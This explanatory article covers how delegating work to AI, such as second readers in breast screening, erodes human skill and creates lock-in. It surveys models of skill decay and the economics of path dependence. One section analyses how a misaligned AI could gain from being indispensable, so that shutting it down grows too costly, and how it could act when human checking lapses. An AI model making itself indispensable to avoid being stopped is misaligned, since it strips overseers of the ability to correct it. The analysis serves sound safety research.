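# Why delegation to AI can become hard to undo

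## What makes delegation hard to undo

Delegation to AI means handing a task or decision to an AI or other automated system so that people no longer routinely do it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that human life already depends on delegation to pilots, translators, judges and engineers, and on infrastructure that people barely understand. For AI safety, the important question is whether people can take the work back. A system may turn out to be unreliable, too expensive or misaligned (pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend). Someone then has to stop it and get the work done another way, which may have become difficult because skills have faded, training routes have closed, or the law and surrounding equipment are now designed around the system.

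### From two readers to none

Breast screening is partway through such a change. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers examine every mammogram, or breast X-ray, and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. Disagreements go to arbitration, as does every proposed recall at some centres. Most systems of this kind depend on radiologists, who in Britain need five years of full-time specialist training on top of medical school and a two-year foundation programme, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025).

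The pool of people who do a task can be very small. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) counted 95 radiologists reading all of Norway's screening mammograms in 2024, about 247,000 examinations, each read twice. They estimate that this took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' working time at the country's breast centres.

Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm was the first to replace the second reader with AI in population-wide screening, as Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*. The hospital had good reason to do so, because in a trial there, one radiologist working in parallel with an AI detected more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than two radiologists did. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader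 in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past screening records of 50,000 women from two London centres to test a Google system as the second reader. Accuracy was no worse than with two people, within a margin fixed in advance, and the number of human readings fell by 46%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other, so people still did much of the difficult work.

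The NHS's EDITH trial is testing whether AI can replace one of the two human readers in live breast cancer screening, as the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman reports in *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Much of the reason for it is a staff shortage. Warren and colleagues put the British shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, forecast to reach 40% by 2028.

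The last stage, in which nobody has the training to read the images, is still hypothetical, but the steps towards it are easy to trace. With AI as one of two readers, the average Norwegian radiologist would do about 2,600 readings a year instead of about 5,200. Hovda and colleagues mention a possible further step, in which no radiologist looks at examinations that two AI models classify as negative. Trainees would then see few ordinary images. Agarwal and colleagues already ask whether AI triage of chest and bone X-rays will leave trainees enough routine cases to learn from, and they think hospitals may need to train fewer breast radiologists for screening. Once the radiologists who learned to read without AI had retired, the programme could still run and women would still get their results, but nobody on the staff would be able to read the images.

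Several things make that outcome less likely. British rules still require trained human readers to verify AI-generated reports, and European guidelines call for double reading. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the profession task by task, finds job losses from AI unlikely within five years because growth in imaging volume should offset productivity gains. But even if radiologists stayed fully employed on other work, they could still lose the ability to read screening mammograms.

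### Reversal, replacement and the ratchet

Reversal means taking a delegated function back into human hands at an acceptable level of performance. Replacement means swapping one automated system for another, which leaves the delegation in place. Plans for the one can look like plans for the other. Before the change at S:t Göran, staff and outside experts drew up a list of 23 risks. They feared that dependence on the vendor would make a move to another vendor costly, and the remedy was to prepare for a change of AI provider. They also feared that junior radiologists would never reach their seniors' competence once the second reader had gone. For this they proposed shadow assessments, in which juniors read images for practice. If the hospital ever had to do without AI altogether, only the shadow assessments would be of any help. (The list records what people expected in brainstorming sessions,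 so it is evidence of foresight and not of harm.)

Switching off an AI system does not fully undo the delegation either. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations often expect human capability to return by itself once they withdraw a system. They may instead be short of skilled staff and of tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pass on through practice. Staff may also have lost confidence in their judgement, and the workflow may still have a gap where the system's output used to go.

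A ratchet is a process in which each step of delegation makes reversal harder. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes one such loop. Delegating a task gives people fewer chances to practice the skill. If the skill declines as a result, doing the task without AI becomes less effective or more expensive, which makes further delegation more attractive. The AI's advantage then grows even if the AI does not improve, because the human alternative gets worse.

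Delegation to an AI tool acts as a ratchet if leaving becomes harder as delegation goes on, which is different from the tool simply being useful. A hospital that keeps an AI reader because it finds more cancers is making a sensible choice, whether or not it could easily leave. Suppose the AI's accuracy dropped after the hospital bought new mammography machines, or the vendor trebled its price. If going back to two human readers would now be much harder than it was three years earlier, there is a ratchet, however good the tool had been until then. The extreme case is lock-in, where users stay with an arrangement because leaving is too difficult or expensive, even if they would not choose it afresh.

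A poor tool can also stay in use without a ratchet. In 1998 American regulators approved computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, for mammography. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* recounts that fewer than 5% of potential users adopted it until Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for readings that used it. By 2016 more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had such a system, although several studies had found no gain in diagnostic accuracy, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. Money kept the software in place, but radiologists went on reading the images themselves, so a clinic that dropped it would have lost some income but very little of its ability to read mammograms.

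### What reversal costs

Undoing delegation to AI takes ability, time, money, permission and willingness. It helps to consider these separately because an organisation can have plenty of four and still be stuck without the fifth.

Ability is whether anyone can do the work to an acceptable standard. It includes the ability to check the work, which may be lost at the same time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but can no longer judge the result accurately. Time is how long it takes to rebuild what has been lost. The NHS invites women for screening every three years, and specialist training alone takes five years, so a service that had to start with new trainees would miss more than a full round of screening before the first of them qualified.

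Taking work back from AI requires money for salaries, retraining and equipment, and usually for a period of running the old and new arrangements side by side. The cost depends heavily on how far delegation has gone. If Norway gave one of its two readings to AI and then reversed the decision, it would need about 3.3 person-years of radiologist time across the whole country, which is a modest expense while the radiologists still exist. If they no longer did, Norway would also have to pay for a system to train new ones. Even with enough money, a country cannot hire radiologists whom nobody has trained, as the British shortage already shows.

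Permission is whether laws, regulators, insurers and contracts allow a return to human work. At present they mostly favour the human reader, but that can change as courts and regulators get used to the machines. Willingness is whether managers, staff and the public want to go back. At S:t Göran, participants noticed that colleagues became less reluctant to accept the AI as they gained experience with it and saw its benefits. A good tool should have that effect, but it also means that a later proposal to return to two human readers would go to people who are used to working without the second.

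Seven mechanisms push these costs up:

- Skill atrophy, the loss of an acquired ability through lack of practice, weakens the people who used to do the work.
- Institutions disappear along with their tacit knowledge when the training pipeline, the sequence of junior work, instruction and supervision that turns novices into experts, has no more novices in it.
- Organisations sink money into data systems, buildings and staffing plans that fit the automated process, and would have to spend it again to go back.
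- Competition penalises a firm or state that reverts alone while its rivals keep the savings.
- Law can turn an option into a duty once courts make AI use part of the standard of care, the level of caution they expect of a competent professional or firm.
- Designers remove the human-operable interface, meaning the controls, displays, documents and procedures through which a person can run a system directly.
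- Vendors, managers and others whose income or standing depends on the system acquire an interest in defending it.

These obstacles to undoing delegation need different remedies. A hospital can arrange practice for its own junior staff, but it cannot alone change what courts expect or what its competitors charge.

### If the system turns out to be misaligned

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI system can be hard to switch off once finance, logistics, medicine or other essential services rely on it. They accept that the common answer to worries about dangerous AI, that someone can switch it off, is true and useful in many settings. But an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative and stopping the system would stop the service.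 They therefore ask whether delegation can be reversed in practice, and give little weight to a nominal right to withdraw it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A health authority that can turn off its AI reader at any moment, but cannot then screen anybody, still controls the machine but has lost control of screening. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and to systems far below superintelligence. Chin and colleagues consider their argument close to the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental AI disruption.

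The disruption that reversing delegation would cause matters well before anyone is certain that something is wrong. Suppose operators think there is a probability *p* that a system is misaligned, that leaving a misaligned system running would do harm *H*, and that stopping it would do harm *C* whether or not the suspicion is correct. If they compare only expected harm, they should stop it when *pH* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *C* is a twentieth of *H*, they should stop the system once their suspicion exceeds 5%. If years of delegation have raised *C* to half of *H*, the same operators will wait until they think the system is more likely than not to be misaligned, and evidence that strong may come late. Real operators have other options, such as restricting a system or stopping part of it, but delegation that raises *C* still makes it rational to tolerate more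 suspicion.

A fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures that can perform a function when the automated system is unavailable, lowers *C*. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can keep interruption tolerable. A second AI system is a weaker safeguard when people want to leave the first because of a fault than it is in an ordinary outage. Systems that share models or data can produce correlated errors, so the replacement may have the same fault.

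Even a harmless image classifier can set off the loop of disuse and further delegation. But a misaligned system that can plan would gain from being indispensable, because continued operation can help a system complete its task even when survival is not part of its goal. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as conditional on the system and its constraints, and do not expect all capable AIs to seize power or resist being stopped. A misaligned system might not need to resist if its users had already made themselves so dependent on it that stopping it would do them too much harm.

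### What kinds of evidence there are

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which, once human capability gets close to zero, even removing the AI completely cannot restore it, because relearning is assumed to require some remaining skill. That assumption may or may not hold for a real profession. Novices also start with no skill, but they have teachers, and perhaps books and old cases, to learn from.

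Experiments can take the automation away and measure what people can still do. They provide the best evidence on cause, and they can test Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation removes the routine practice people need for the rare moments when they must step in. But they seldom last long enough to show what happens to the training of new professionals. Field studies follow working professionals under real conditions, where caseloads, staffing and software tend to change at the same time as delegation, so its effects are harder to isolate.

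Histories of abandoned capabilities span decades, which experiments cannot, and they include the attempt to rebuild what was lost. But historians mostly write about losses that somebody later regretted, so these cases cannot show how often a lost capability turns out to matter. Statutes, court rulings and design documents establish whether there is a duty to use a system or whether a manual control still exists, but not whether anyone could operate the control.

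The most relevant evidence comes from organisations that withdrew an automated system, but few of these cases are well documented. Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it penalised women. Frimpong could find no independently verified account of how the company's hiring changed afterwards, and treats that absence as a finding. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm is much better documented because of a parliamentary inquiry, but the record deals more with wrongly accused families and their compensation than with the skills of the officials who had to work without it. Programmes that deliberately maintain human skills show what the upkeep costs and whether organisations keep paying for it. Most are probably run by organisations that already had a reason to worry about losing those skills, so they are a poor guide to what other organisations will do.

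## Mathematical models of skill loss and growing reliance

Two equations are enough to describe the loop of disuse and further delegation, one for how practice affects skill and the other for how results affect reliance. Such models are useful because building one requires stating exactly what must be true for delegation to become hard to reverse, and some of those conditions are not obvious. The models cannot show that any profession is losing its skills.

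### Skill and reliance in two equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow one person who does many similar tasks with an AI available. The person's skill, *S*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect unaided performance. *D* is the share of tasks that the person delegates, and *A* is the skill of the AI. The expected error on a task is (1 − *S*)² for the person and (1 − *A*)² for the AI. Skill changes as follows:

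rate of change of *S* = *S*(1 − *S*) × [(1 − *D*)(1 − *S*) − Δ*DS*]

The term (1 − *D*)(1 − *S*) represents learning, and it is larger when people do more of the tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn. The term Δ*DS* represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with current skill, and Δ sets its strength. The factor *S*(1 − *S*) keeps skill between 0 and 1, but it also makes learning extremely slow for anyone with almost no skill. Huang and Vishnoi call this factor a modelling choice and don't claim that people really learn this way.

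Reliance responds to results:

rate of change of *D* = κ*D*(1 − *D*) × [(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

People delegate more when their own error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust.

Suppose an employer fixes delegation *D* at 30% and the decay strength Δ is 2. Skill then settles at (1 − *D*)/(1 − *D* + Δ*D*), which is 0.54. Everyone ends up at this level regardless of where they start, because people above it forget faster than they learn and people below it do the reverse. If the employer later cuts delegation, skill rises again, so the loss of skill under fixed delegation is reversible.

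Delegation can become a trap when people adjust it according to their results. If an AI has a skill of 0.5, a person who delegates exactly a third of their tasks can sustain the same skill and has no reason to change. This balance point, called a saddle in mathematics, is unstable. If the person delegates slightly more, their skill falls below the AI's, so they delegate more and lose more skill, until they have no skill and delegate everything. If they delegate slightly less, their skill rises above the AI's, so they rely on it less and improve further, until they have full skill and delegate nothing.

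In general, the saddle is at a skill of *A* and delegation of (1 − *A*)/(1 − *A* + Δ*A*). If the AI improves from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves from a skill of 0.5 and delegation of 1/3 to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of 1/9. A person has to practice more, and so delegate less, to keep up with a better AI.

A dividing line runs through the saddle and separates the combinations of skill and delegation that end well from those that end badly. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the line never falls as skill rises, so beginners are the most fragile, since even modest delegation can put them above it. They also prove that the line never rises as the AI improves. Suppose a user has a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of their tasks. With the weaker AI, the line at that skill is at 33%, so the user is just below it and will end up fully skilled. With the stronger AI, the line is at 11% for someone with a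 skill of 0.8 and no higher for someone less skilled, so the same user, still delegating 30%, is well above it and will end up with no skill. Their output improves at first because the stronger AI does its 30% of the work better, so they see no warning in their results.

As a remedy, Huang and Vishnoi consider making users count the value of keeping their own skill as a penalty for delegating. In the example, the AI's error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.04, so the penalty would have to be 0.21 to move the line back to where it was. Users would have to ignore the whole improvement when deciding how much to delegate, which would be hard for anyone whose employer is paying for the better tool.

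Two features of the model may make the outcome look starker than it is. First, the only stable outcomes are total delegation and none, whereas many people seem to use a tool for part of their work without drifting to either extreme. Second, the model assumes that without AI, practice eventually makes everyone perfect. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI gains from it for a limited time and then does worse than they would have done without it, but the proof depends on this assumption. If practice raised most people's skill only to 0.7, someone who relied entirely on an AI with a skill of 0.8 would keep producing better work than an unaided colleague, and their loss of skill would show only when the AI was unavailable.

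In a variant of the model where people learn something by studying the AI's output, even someone who delegates everything keeps some skill in the low-skill outcome. If that learning is as strong as forgetting, they keep half the AI's skill, or 0.4 in the example. People at 0.4 would find it far easier to take work back from the AI than people with no skill.

### The claimed threshold at 0.85

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han build a similar model for a whole society and draw bolder conclusions from it. In the same symbols, their equations are:

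rate of change of *S* = α(*S* + ε)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*) − β*SD*

rate of change of *D* = γ(*A* − *S*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and γ the speed at which people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves. The term with δ adds peer pressure, since people delegate more when others do. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little from teaching. The model again has two stable outcomes, full skill and no skill.

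Park, Kim and Han then simulate 100 people over 200 time steps. When AI capability is below 0.80, average skill stays above 0.80. It drops to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where the fall is steepest, and find it between 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the other parameters.

In the equations, the high-skill outcome remains stable until AI capability reaches 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. For any weaker AI, the outcome a society reaches depends on where it starts. A population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its work keeps nearly all its skill with any AI below 1. The 100 simulated people start at about 0.80 and delegate 10%, so an AI at 0.85 is more capable than most of them from the first step. Park, Kim and Han attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations that push people across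 the dividing line. Those fluctuations may contribute, but the figure of 0.85 probably depends a good deal on the simulation's starting values.

The claim that skill loss is nearly irreversible has a similar weakness. At zero skill, people relearn at a rate of only 0.0005 per time step, even if they stop delegating completely. Park, Kim and Han estimate that regaining half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But learning speeds up in their equation as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 time units, and another part of their paper gives 77.8. Under total delegation, skill takes about 100 units to fall from 1 to 0.05, so a society that withdrew the AI could recover roughly as fast as it lost the skill. People stay dependent mostly because the AI remains available and better than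 they are, so they never do the 92 units of practice.

The simulations also test two ways of forcing people to practise, AI outages and required work without AI, both with an AI capability of 0.9. If the AI never fails, skill settles at 0.127. If it is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settles at 0.346, which is 2.7 times as high. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, or about one working day a week, raises skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The baseline is 0.159 rather than 0.127 because these runs include occasional AI failures. Park, Kim and Han describe the increase as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct, but 0.305 is still well below the 0.5 that they treat as the threshold for resilience. Crossing that threshold takes 40% mandatory practice.

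The evidence behind the model is thin. Park, Kim and Han took one published figure for the decline in skill in each of four fields (education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation) and chose the speed of forgetting that reproduces it. A single adjustable number can always reproduce a single data point, so the fit doesn't test the model, as they acknowledge. Some of the conversions are also rough. For instance, because 38% of airline pilots failed a set of tasks, they count the average pilot as having lost 38% of their skill.

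Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits the 102 scores closely with only three parameters. But internet use is only a proxy for delegation, and curricula, migration and the pandemic also affected scores. More importantly, Park, Kim and Han treat internet use as a given input and use only the equation for skill. The threshold and the trap come from skill and delegation affecting each other, which the PISA data do not test.

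Park, Kim and Han also estimate AI capability by dividing AI benchmark scores by expert human scores. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was already just past the threshold in March 2023, at 0.86. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, a level at which skill falls almost to zero in the simulations. If benchmark scores were the right measure, the collapse should have begun years ago. The researchers caution that benchmarks may overstate real competence, which is surely right, but then nobody can tell which side of the threshold a given profession is on. The simulations also run in abstract time steps, so the lack of a collapse so far cannot rule out a later one. Park, Kim and Han describe the threshold as a hypothesis, and it should be treated as no more than that.

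### Lock-in when anyone can relearn

In both models, people with little skill learn slowly, but lock-in also occurs in a model without that assumption, presented in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026). In this model, beginners learn faster than anyone else, and people choose whether to work with AI by copying peers who do better.

In this model, an expert's unaided work is worth 1, and a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more. But once everyone relies on AI, the value of AI-assisted work has to fall to 0.32 in the basic case before the population goes back. Anyone who returns to unaided work starts with hardly any skill and produces poor results, so others have no reason to copy them until they improve, and most give up before then.

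Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not affect that point, but it does affect how easily a population becomes dependent. Fast retraining therefore matters more to a reversal than how quickly the old skill faded. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill held by people who still work unaided counts about three times as much towards a return as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill keeps eroding until they switch.

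A temporary advantage can be enough to cause lock-in. Lambiotte temporarily raises the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returns it to 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, roughly 16 weeks at the higher value leaves the population relying on AI after the value returns to 0.6, although people did not rely on it at that value before.

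Lock-in is less likely in work where originality has value. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models AI-assisted work as losing value as it spreads, because outputs become alike. If this effect is stronger than the effect of skill loss, the population settles into a stable mixture of AI users and unaided workers, without lock-in. The workforce is still divided, with some people highly skilled and others dependent. Lock-in also weakens when people stay with one way of working for a long time, since the unaided workers then keep their skills and remain worth copying. With a moderate penalty for sameness, two outcomes are possible when AI-assisted work is worth between 0.33 and 0.92 of an expert's work if people switch often, but only between 0.79 and 0.96 if they switch slowly. The penalty for sameness may help prevent lock-in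 among novelists and designers, but it is unlikely to help in breast screening, where originality isn't wanted.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

People in these models gradually become dependent because they look only at current results, but an organisation that plans ahead can still end up with a weak human fallback. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has to catch errors with the help of an automated checker, which is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation knows that skills fade without practice, pays for practice and training, and bears the full cost of every error it misses.

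Gan and Gan add up three sources of evidence about an error, measured in the same units: what anyone could notice, what trained staff can notice, and what the checker reports. If the total is *E* and the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the share of errors it catches is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below √*E* − 1.645. Each extra unit of evidence raises this share by less than the one before. When the checker improves, an extra unit of human skill therefore catches fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so the organisation buys less skill.

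The organisation with the best checker keeps a human skill of only 0.48. The checker contributes 16 and untrained observation 0.25, so the total is 16.73 and the organisation catches 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the total falls to 0.73 and the organisation catches 21.5%. The organisation with the weakest checker keeps a skill of 5.12 and loses much less when its checker fails.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
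|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once and new training takes effect in the next period. Slower training would leave the organisation exposed for longer.

The organisation's choice is reasonable by its own standards. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% and 23.0% respectively. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whether errors arrive at random. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker who could choose the moment would strike just as the checker failed, when 78.5% of errors get through. The same would be true of a misaligned AI whose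 work the organisation was checking. Requiring the organisation to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided would raise its costs by about 15% with the best checker and would not raise them with the other two.

The result assumes that human skill and the checker are substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable because their output needs interpreting. The two London screening centres, where an AI second reader would have sent many more cases to arbitration, may be an example. In the model, substitution holds if the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound work, or if the checker can catch at least half of errors without trained staff. The result also requires people to contribute while the checker is working. If an organisation kept a separate team solely for outages, a better checker would not by itself make that team less valuable. Gan and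 Gan chose the parameters for illustration, including a loss of 15% of skill per period, so the figures show that a large gap is possible but do not estimate its size in any real organisation.

### Which conclusions can be tested

Some of these conclusions follow from the assumptions alone. If people delegate more whenever an AI outperforms them, and lose skill whenever they delegate, then a better AI must make the low-skill outcome easier to reach. Data could still show that an assumption is false for a particular job, where forgetting, for instance, may be too slow to matter. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI can lower long-run productivity only if people forget fast enough, and with almost no forgetting nearly everyone returns to the highest skill level.

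Huang and Vishnoi propose a direct test of the trap. Researchers would record how much of their work people delegate, measure their skill with occasional unaided tasks, and estimate the dividing line from the first part of the data. People who start on the same side of the line should end up alike, and those who start on opposite sides should diverge. If everyone settled at a similar moderate level, the model would be wrong for that kind of work.

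For tasks in which skill can fall to zero, Frigerio and colleagues derive a relation that a survey could check. Once a population has settled, the gap in average skill between unaided workers and AI users should equal the variance of skill across the population divided by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share using AI. If half the population uses AI and the variance is 0.05, the gap should be 0.2.

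To study skill loss in checking work, Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to teams in random order and testing the teams at intervals with the tool switched off. They would also give some randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. The study would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures the combined contribution of skill and untrained observation with a standard error of about 0.8 in their units, while the loss they would expect in one period is only 0.37. The comparison with teams that do not yet have the tool is essential. As *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out, an unaided test after a period of AI use measures what people can do now, not what they would have learned without AI.

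The models' predictions differ most about what happens after an AI is withdrawn. If skill simply decays with disuse, it should climb back towards its old level once people practise again, but Park, Kim and Han predict that it will stagnate if it has fallen far enough. An experiment could settle this for a given task by withdrawing the AI for long enough to measure any recovery as well as the initial drop. It would need to include people who learned the task with AI from the start, because a quick recovery among experienced staff may only mean that they had not forgotten much.

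## Why one firm or state may be unable to revert alone

An organisation that wants to take work back from an AI, and still has the staff to do it, may be unable to afford to while its competitors keep delegating. The economics of competing technologies partly explains why. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience, suppliers make compatible parts and workers learn to use them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that under these conditions chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may be inefficient and that standard taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the sequence of earlier events as well as on present conditions.

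### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once a large enough majority happens to use one side, everyone else joins them. The other side might have been just as good or better, but by then no driver can gain by switching alone.

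Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts a numerical example from Arthur in which technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time. At the start, half of the users value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later. At first, people choose the technology they prefer. But once A is more than 20 users ahead, its lead adds more than 2 points to its relative value, which outweighs the other group's preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. If users arrive in random order, each technology is equally likely to win, and the contest is over after about 440 users on average.

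Neither technology is better overall in that example, but Arthur also shows how a worse technology can win. Suppose everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Every user chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

Correcting this mistake costs more the longer a government waits. At the outset, it could establish B for a total of about 63 by paying the first user 6 and each later user a little less, until B was worth more than A without a subsidy. After 90 people had adopted A, the same policy would cost about 380. A subsidy too small to persuade the next user to choose B would achieve nothing, but a large one would eventually drive A out.

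AI systems plausibly have increasing returns of this kind, since vendors learn from their customers and other companies build products to work with popular systems. Human work has them too, because training courses need enough students and beginners need experienced colleagues. Each employer that delegates therefore makes working without AI a little harder for the rest. But users in Arthur's model choose once and never switch, so it better explains why newcomers would delegate than why existing users could not go back.

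### How common harmful lock-in is

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that harmful lock-in should be rare, because people can look ahead and coordinate. As Puffert recounts, they pointed out that the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. By their reasoning, if nobody finds it worthwhile to correct an apparent mistake, the correction would probably cost more than it gained.

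Their best-known evidence concerns the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David had presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that claims of a dramatic advantage for the rival Dvorak layout rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert prefers an estimate of about 10%, but he accepts that switching would not have been worth it.

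He replies that people often cannot tell in advance which technology will turn out better, and that lock-in may happen before they find out. Even people who know which technology is better may be unable to switch. Britain's railways kept using small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian calculates that modern wagons would have saved about 56% in operating costs. The railways would have gained little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, and collieries and other owners had a right to compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

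Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that markets correct many such mistakes, but their objection is weaker for a return to human work than for keyboards. The correction they describe depends on somebody owning the better alternative and being able to profit from it later. An AI vendor can sell at a loss now and raise its prices once customers depend on it. Nobody owns human skill in the same way, because workers take it with them when they change jobs.

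### When every competitor would prefer to go back

Suppose two competing firms have delegated the same function to AI and both regret it. Restoring human control would be worth 5 to each firm in resilience and would cost it 3. A firm that does so alone has to charge more than its rival, which then takes customers worth 4 from it. The table gives the firm's gain first and then its rival's, compared with leaving things as they are. The numbers are illustrative.

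| | Rival keeps delegating | Rival restores human control |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps delegating | 0, 0 | 4, −2 |
| Firm restores human control | −2, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each firm would gain 2 if both restored human control. But each does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. A firm that delegates gets 0 instead of −2 if its rival also delegates, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival restores human control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms keep delegating. A promise to restore human control together would not help much, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

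An agreement could be enough if taking a rival's customers were less profitable. Suppose the firm that kept delegating gained only 1 from its rival's customers, perhaps because it had no spare capacity. Each firm would then prefer to restore human control if it expected the other to do the same, so it would need only assurance that the other would. North American railways were in a similar position when they had several track gauges, because each company benefited from using the same gauge as its neighbours. Cooperation between independent companies helped bring about a common standard.

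In the harder case, a shared rule can change the payoffs. If a regulator fined any firm that kept delegating 3, restoring human control would be the better choice whatever the rival did (2 against 1, or −2 against −3). Any fine above 2 would work. Firms could also share the cost. If a levy of 3 on each firm paid for human staff at any firm that wanted them, a firm that went back would no longer have to charge more than its rival, so it would keep its customers and gain 2. A firm that kept delegating would pay the levy and get nothing in return. Both remedies have to cover every serious competitor, which is difficult when some are abroad and harder still when the competitors are states, with no authority above them.

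Competition also makes an operator tolerate more suspicion that its AI is misaligned. The earlier threshold of 5% assumes that stopping does a twentieth as much harm as misalignment, and that the operator counts harm to everyone. Suppose instead that three quarters of the harm from misalignment would fall on other people, and that stopping would also lose the operator customers worth another twentieth of the total harm from misalignment. An operator that considered only its own losses would keep the system running until it was 40% sure the AI was misaligned.

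### Who pays to keep people in practice

A firm can make it easier to return to human work later by keeping its staff in practice, but the staff may then leave for a competitor. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this problem over two periods. A firm decides how much of an AI-assisted task to route through workers who are less productive than the AI. Involving them lowers output now but builds skill that the firm will need when the AI fails.

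As the AI gets more reliable, workers find it harder to keep that skill because they have to work without the AI less often. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, a firm whose AI fails 45% of the time has to route about 57% of the work through people to preserve their skill. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the firm has to route 92% of the work through people.

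A firm whose workers cannot leave invests most in the skills of its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and raising their skill adds less to the wage bill. Once workers can move, the firm may be paying for skill that a competitor will use. If workers care little about building skills when they choose a job, firms usually invest less than they would if workers could not leave, and never more.

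If workers care a lot about their skills, a firm has a reason to attract them by offering practice, especially since the main model assumes all firms pay the same market wage for a given skill. This incentive is strongest for workers who are almost as good as the AI, so worker mobility can shift practice away from the people who need it most. Where those people are mostly juniors, the training pipeline would suffer even while firms competed to develop their senior staff.

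In one numerical example, one of two identical firms keeps its workers fully involved, while the other leaves the work to AI and later hires from the same pool of skilled people. The firm that builds no skill earns 7.73 per worker, and the firm that builds it earns 7.47. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the result shows only that such free-riding is possible. If the AI were more reliable, firms would generally gain less from a competitor's training, but they would also have less reason to train anyone. The firm that builds skill would still do worse if it stopped, so some human skill survives in the industry, a better outcome than in the prisoner's dilemma.

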